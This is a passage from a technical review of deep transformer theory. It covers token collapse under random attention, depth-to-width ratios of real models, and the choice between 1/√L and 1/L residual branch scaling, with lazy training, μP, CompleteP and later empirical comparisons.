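Here N is the rescaling and η is the step size. With value weights of variance 1/d, each head's output has a squared length of about 1 once the tokens are alike. Averaging over H heads leaves 1/H of that. The sum over layers of the squared step sizes is therefore

T = η² L / H.

This T is the number of layers multiplied by the squared size of the attention output relative to the residual stream, so it differs from L/d.

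If T is close to zero, the tokens barely move. If T is of order one, they follow a stochastic differential equation on the sphere. If T is much larger, the noise dominates. The noise in the proof is Gaussian because of the central limit theorem over layers, so the proof works even for a single head. For networks with weak branches, this resolves the earlier difficulty with heads. One layer's output can have heavy tails, but the sum of 60 such outputs is much closer to Gaussian.

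With mean-zero Gaussian weights, tokens become alike because each layer adds almost the same random vector to every token, as in the uniform-attention recursion. This happens even though the average effect of a head on a token is zero, which means that nothing pulls the tokens together directly.

When the width is large and attention nearly uniform, the average similarity obeys the logistic equation

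dρ/dT = ρ(1 − ρ),

so ρ/(1 − ρ) grows by a factor of e^T. A similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.23 at T = 1 and 0.94 at T = 5. This agrees with the post-norm recursion, which multiplies the ratio by 1 + c_att in every block. For the 48-block decoder of Wang, Han and colleagues, with c_att = 1/9, the logistic formula gives 0.96 and the exact recursion 0.95.

A more general version applies to tokens that all have the same pairwise similarity:

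dρ/dT = (1 − ρ)(ρ + g − ρY),

where g is the sum over t of A_st A_s′t, averaged over the weights, for two different tokens s and s′. Uniform attention makes Y and g both equal to 1/n and gives back the logistic equation. If each token attends to a single random other, Y is close to 1 and g is about 1/n. The rate then falls to about (1 − ρ)/n, so sharp attention almost stops the collapse.

The proven bound on an actual network's deviation from this curve is of order √(T/d), with an additional logarithmic dependence on the number of tokens n, multiplied by e^(CT). Here C is of order 1 + vn, where v is the score variance. For the vision transformer with v = 0.094 and n = 196, vn is about 18, so the bound is too large to be useful at T = 1. The theorem behind the logistic equation requires even smaller scores. The formulas may well hold more widely, since they match the recursion, but the proofs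 cover only attention closer to uniform than in ordinary networks.

A third result assumes infinitely many tokens spread smoothly over the whole sphere, with extremely sharp attention. The similarity between two tokens then hardly changes until T is comparable to d. This result is hard to connect with real sequences, because covering a sphere in hundreds of dimensions takes exponentially many tokens.

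These results suggest keeping the value variance at 1/d and T at order one. If the attention output is as large as the stream before scaling, keeping T at order one means scaling the branches by 1/√L, the remedy Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues derived in 2022. Larger scores also slow the collapse, but they risk entropy collapse. *Homogenized Transformers* examines only the forward pass, not how either choice affects learning.

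### Where real models lie

The table below gives the depth-to-width ratio for several networks. The last two columns give the standard deviation of ln q, first for a chain with one random matrix per block and no skip connections, then for branches of scale 1/√L.

| Network | Blocks L | Width d | L/d | Chain without skips | 1/√L branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
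| LLaMA 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Vision transformer (Alekseev) | 12 | 768 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Post-norm decoder (Wang, Han and colleagues) | 48 | 512 | 0.094 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Image classifier (Cowsik and colleagues) | 16 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Shaped attention simulation | 150 | 200 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.14 |
| BERT encoder (Kedia and colleagues) | 192 | 256 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
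| BERT encoder (Kedia and colleagues) | 768 | 128 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.18 |

Averages are reliable for large language models because their depth-to-width ratio is about 0.01, and skip connections and normalisation each reduce the fluctuations further. The random seed changes q at initialisation by a few per cent. Without skip connections, the four weight matrices and ReLU-like function in each block would raise the variance of ln q to about 7L/d. For LLaMA 70B, this gives a standard deviation of only 0.27, so q would still be fairly predictable.

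Without skip connections, the deep, narrow encoders of Kedia and colleagues would be far into the random regime. With weak branches, the expected fluctuation is below 20 per cent even at 768 blocks and a width of 128, which fits their finding that formulas for averages were accurate to within 10 per cent across such shapes. The proportional limit of the Shaped Transformer therefore applies to networks that are narrow for their depth and have strong branches, and few transformers in use have both properties.

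Networks without residual connections are the exception, since nothing dilutes their random factors. He, Martens and colleagues used orthogonal value and output matrices in such networks, which removes this source of randomness from attention at any width. The remaining fluctuations come from the MLPs, whose weights would also need to be orthogonal.

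## Stable at initialisation but slow to learn: the size of weight updates

Scaling every residual branch by 1/√L keeps a deep transformer's tokens distinct and its squared norm nearly the same from one random draw to the next. Scaling by 1/L does the same, with even less change from block to block. Both networks look trainable from their initial statistics, and the two exponents that Cowsik and colleagues used to predict test loss tend to zero in both as L grows. But the two scalings differ in how much each block can change during training, which calculations at initialisation alone don't capture.

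### Random outputs partly cancel, learned changes line up

Write the update in block l as x → x + L^(−a) F_l(x), where F_l is a residual branch. (Counting one branch per block keeps the arithmetic simple.) At initialisation the outputs of different blocks are nearly perpendicular, so their squared norms add. If each F_l(x) has variance c, the L blocks together add

L · c L^(−2a) = c L^(1−2a)

to q. This stays bounded at any depth if a is at least 1/2. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found the same boundary for ReLU branches without normalisation. In the limit of infinite depth, q diverges if a is below 1/2, grows by a fixed factor at 1/2 and keeps its initial value above 1/2.

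During training, the skip path copies the gradient from block to block, so all blocks receive nearly the same gradient and push the stream in nearly the same direction. The lengths of their changes therefore add, rather than the squared lengths as at initialisation. If training changes each branch's output by an amount u before the L^(−a) scaling, the L blocks together move the stream by about L · L^(−a) u = L^(1−a) u. For this to stay of order one, u must scale as L^(a−1). Adam's steps are about as large as the learning rate, so with Adam the learning rate must scale the same way.

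With a = 1, every branch can change by a fixed amount however deep the network is. With a = 1/2, the change per branch must shrink as 1/√L. The following values are for 100 blocks whose branch outputs have size 1 before scaling, and a total learned change of size 1.

| | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch multiplier | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Random contribution of all blocks at initialisation | 1 | 0.1 |
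| Learned change from each block | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learned change relative to the branch's initial output | 10% | 100% |

Zhou and Bordelon (*Sliding Networks*, 2026) found both kinds of addition in GPT-2 networks. They compared the sum of the squared changes that the blocks make to the stream with the square of the total change. The two are equal if the contributions are perpendicular. After training, the square of the total was substantially larger, so contributions from different depths had become aligned. Before training, the squared changes added up to about 100 times the squared norm of the embeddings. The (q, p) recursion gives a similar ratio for the smallest GPT-2. If its token and position vectors both have a standard deviation of 0.02, the stream starts at q = 0.0008, and the scaled-down MLPs add about 0.09.

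Random contributions also align if every block has the same weights. For transformers that apply one set of layers N times, *Loop-μP* (2026) derives a branch factor of 1/N instead of the 1/√N that is enough for N independent layers.

### Lazy training

In *lazy training*, the weights barely move and the model behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights W₀, as *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines it:

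f(x; W₀ + ΔW) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀) · ΔW.

The gradient ∇f(x; W₀) depends only on the input and the random initial weights, so it acts as a fixed set of random features. Training only changes how these features are weighted. Lazy models can still fit their training data, and very large ones can reach zero training loss. A two-layer ReLU network becomes lazy if its initial weights are large.

Dey and colleagues showed how depth can make a branch lazy. Take a branch with two weights and, for simplicity, let everything be one-dimensional and linear, so that x → x + L^(−a) W₂ W₁ x. Updating both weights changes the output by

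L^(−a) (ΔW₂ W₁ + W₂ ΔW₁) x + L^(−a) ΔW₂ ΔW₁ x.

The linear approximation contains only the first term. Since each ΔW scales as L^(a−1), the first term is of order 1/L and the second is of order L^(a−2), which is L^(a−1) times the first. The second term therefore remains comparable to the first at large depth only if a = 1. In simulations of this model with a = 1/2, the network approached its linear approximation at the predicted rate of 1/√L.

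With 32 blocks, 1/√L is still 0.18, so a real transformer with a = 1/2 is only partly lazy. Its residual stream also changes by order one during training, even though each branch is close to linear in its own weights.

*Maximal-update parametrisation* (μP), which goes back to *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), applies the same reasoning to width. It sets how each layer's initial variance, learning rate and fixed multipliers should change with the width d, so that one update changes every layer's activations as much as possible without making them blow up in wide networks. Random weights of standard deviation 1/√d keep each coordinate of Wx at order one, because its d terms partly cancel. Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, with signs that match the inputs, so the d changes add up and the learning rate must scale as 1/d to keep their sum at order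 one. Embeddings keep a fixed learning rate, and the final outputs get a factor of 1/d. Under these rules, the best learning rate for a narrow model is also close to the best one for a wide model, so researchers can tune the small model and reuse its settings, which is known as hyperparameter transfer.

### What freezes in an infinitely deep transformer

The width rules don't determine a. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) derives the training dynamics of transformers under stochastic gradient descent as the depth, the number of heads or the size of each head goes to infinity. In the infinite-depth limit, the random part of the stream survives only at a = 1/2, where it behaves like Brownian motion along the depth of the network. However, the weights inside the attention and MLP layers stay at their initial values unless a = 1. A network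 with a = 1 can therefore train its attention, but its blocks do almost nothing at initialisation, so it starts with less structure than a network with a = 1/2.

If the heads also become infinitely large, a = 1/2 leaves every attention score at zero throughout training. Attention then only averages the tokens, so the uniform-attention approximation would also hold for the trained network.

Dividing the attention scores by √d_h, where d_h is the head size, keeps them at order one in a new network. But Bordelon and colleagues showed that after two or more training steps, gradients diverge as d_h grows, and that only division by d_h gives a stable limit. In that limit, all heads in a layer end up computing the same thing. In their small language models, larger heads helped more with the usual √d_h.

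Their experiments on depth used a = 1. Vision transformers with 64 blocks learned more slowly at first than those with 4, as expected when the random part vanishes, but their features were quite similar by the end of training. In the language models, extra depth brought little or no improvement in 10,000 steps. The exact theory covers only gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, and they used rougher scaling arguments for Adam.

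### CompleteP

Dey and colleagues combined μP with a = 1, called the result *CompleteP*, and compared it with a = 1/2 and with unscaled branches. They trained pre-norm language models with AdamW, a version of Adam, on a mixture of web text, academic writing and code. They tuned the settings on a network with 2 blocks and a width of 256, then used the same settings for larger ones. The branch multipliers depend on depth relative to this small network, so at 32 blocks they are 1/16 for a = 1 and 1/4 for a = 1/2.

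The first test covered depths from 2 to 128 blocks, with 300 million training tokens per model. Only a = 1 kept both the best learning rate and the best initial weight scale the same at every depth. With a = 1/2, the best learning rate rose with depth, which is consistent with the branches changing too little.

The second test trained models of 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio. The results for the largest size were as follows.

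| | Unscaled (μP) | a = 1/2 | a = 1 (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 32 blocks, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Validation loss, 179 blocks, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Average accuracy on language tasks, 32 blocks | 54.3% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Average accuracy on language tasks, 179 blocks | 52.0% | 50.1% | 54.3% |

Dey and colleagues estimate that CompleteP needs 11.8 per cent less computation than unscaled branches to reach the same loss at 32 blocks, and 34.4 per cent less at 179. The estimate relies on a curve fitted to three model sizes. They did not retune the learning rate at each depth, so the estimate also reflects how well settings tuned at two blocks carry over to deeper models. They attributed the difference in computation to settings that did not carry over well, so a developer who can retune at each depth would probably gain less from CompleteP.

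### Later tests of 1/√L and 1/L

Later results are mixed. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate transfers across depth equally well with a = 1/2 and a = 1. For their largest model, a = 1/2 was slightly better. Their networks normalise queries and keys, which improves stability, but transfer did not break down without this.

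They also found an error in how the published CompleteP code handled ε, the small constant that Adam adds to its denominators. Dey and colleagues have since corrected it. Branch gradients shrink as L^(−a), so if ε doesn't shrink with them, it can become much larger than they are as L grows, which makes Adam's steps smaller. The error probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Dey and colleagues trained with an ε of 10⁻¹⁶, far smaller than usual.

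Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, favoured a = 1 and argued that the choice depends on the number of weight matrices in a branch. A branch with one matrix has no product ΔW₂ ΔW₁, so 1/√L remains possible. With two or more, as in every transformer, full-sized updates require 1/L. They trained GPT-2-style models up to 256 blocks deep with several newer optimisers, including Muon, which equalises the singular values of each update. The best learning rate stayed nearly constant across depths for a = 1 but often drifted for a = 1/2, and drifted clearly when they added one more matrix to every branch. They left out runs with AdamW alone because earlier work had covered them, so their results do not settle the disagreement between the two AdamW studies.

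Their theory describes one update of a linear network, and they acknowledged that it does not guarantee the lowest loss once each model is tuned separately. With one optimiser, Sophia, the standard scaling reached a lower loss than theirs after tuning.

*GQA-μP* (2026) also supports a = 1. It derives this value by requiring the norm of the stream to stay bounded, without CompleteP's condition against lazy learning. The derivation allows for block contributions that line up, which without scaling would make the norm grow in proportion to the number of blocks. For the random outputs of a new network, 1/√L would also keep the norm bounded.

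Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, studied residual networks made of MLPs with m hidden units and showed that full-sized updates in every block require a branch scale of order √d/(Lm). Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that training at this scale converges to a well-defined limit, with an error of order 1/L + √(d/(Lm)) + 1/√d. For the usual m = 4d, the middle term is 1/(2√L). At 32 blocks it is about 0.09, ignoring constants, which makes it the largest of the three terms for any wide model. Widening the model at this ratio doesn't reduce it.

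### Keeping the random variation as well

*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) argues for 1/√L scaling because it promotes feature diversity, meaning that blocks at nearby depths work on noticeably different vectors. If the residual stream changes by a total of 1 over the whole network, random steps move it by √0.01 = 0.1 across one per cent of the depth, while a smooth learned change moves it by only 0.01.

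Zhou and Bordelon looked for a scaling that keeps both this variation and full-sized updates. With full-sized updates, the random variation depends on the ratio d/(mL), which is 1/(4L) when m = 4d and shrinks towards zero as depth grows. A larger branch scale would restore the variation, but their calculation for one gradient step shows that it also amplifies each update's effect. The learning rate then has to be lower, which makes the branches lazy again.

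They proposed two solutions. One keeps the ratio fixed by growing d faster than m. The other, *Half Copy*, keeps ordinary shapes and starts groups of hidden units as partial copies of one another, so that their random outputs partly align. In transformers with about 815 million parameters, the first method reached a training loss of 0.368, against 0.392 for the standard a = 1 recipe, and Half Copy did better than both. However, the models were trained on Tiny Shakespeare, which has about a million characters, so the comparison mostly measures how fast the networks memorise. At a fixed parameter count, a single wide block gave the lowest loss on that text, whereas GPT-2 models with 12 or 24 blocks clearly beat a one-block version.

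### Does a stable start still come first?

Analyses of weight updates build on the calculation at initialisation. Dey and colleagues list stable initialisation as the first of their three requirements. Zheng and colleagues first derive a ≥ 1/2 from the norm of the residual stream, then narrow this to a = 1. Their estimates of update size assume activations of order one, and would fail if the activations had already exploded. *Homogenized Transformers* treats avoiding collapse as a precondition for learning useful features, but notes that a network can be lazy whether or not its tokens collapse.

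The experiments only partly support this order. When Zheng and colleagues removed layer normalisation, training with unscaled branches became unstable, while training with a = 1 remained stable up to 256 blocks. Dey and colleagues found that networks using the published a = 1/2 recipe became unstable within ten steps despite a stable start, and they had to reduce the learning rates of the biases and normalisation gains as well.

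With normalisation in place, a bounded q was not strictly necessary either. The unscaled networks in the CompleteP comparison violate this first requirement, because their q grows in proportion to depth. With settings tuned at two blocks, they still reached a lower loss at both 32 and 179 blocks than the networks with a = 1/2, which satisfy it.
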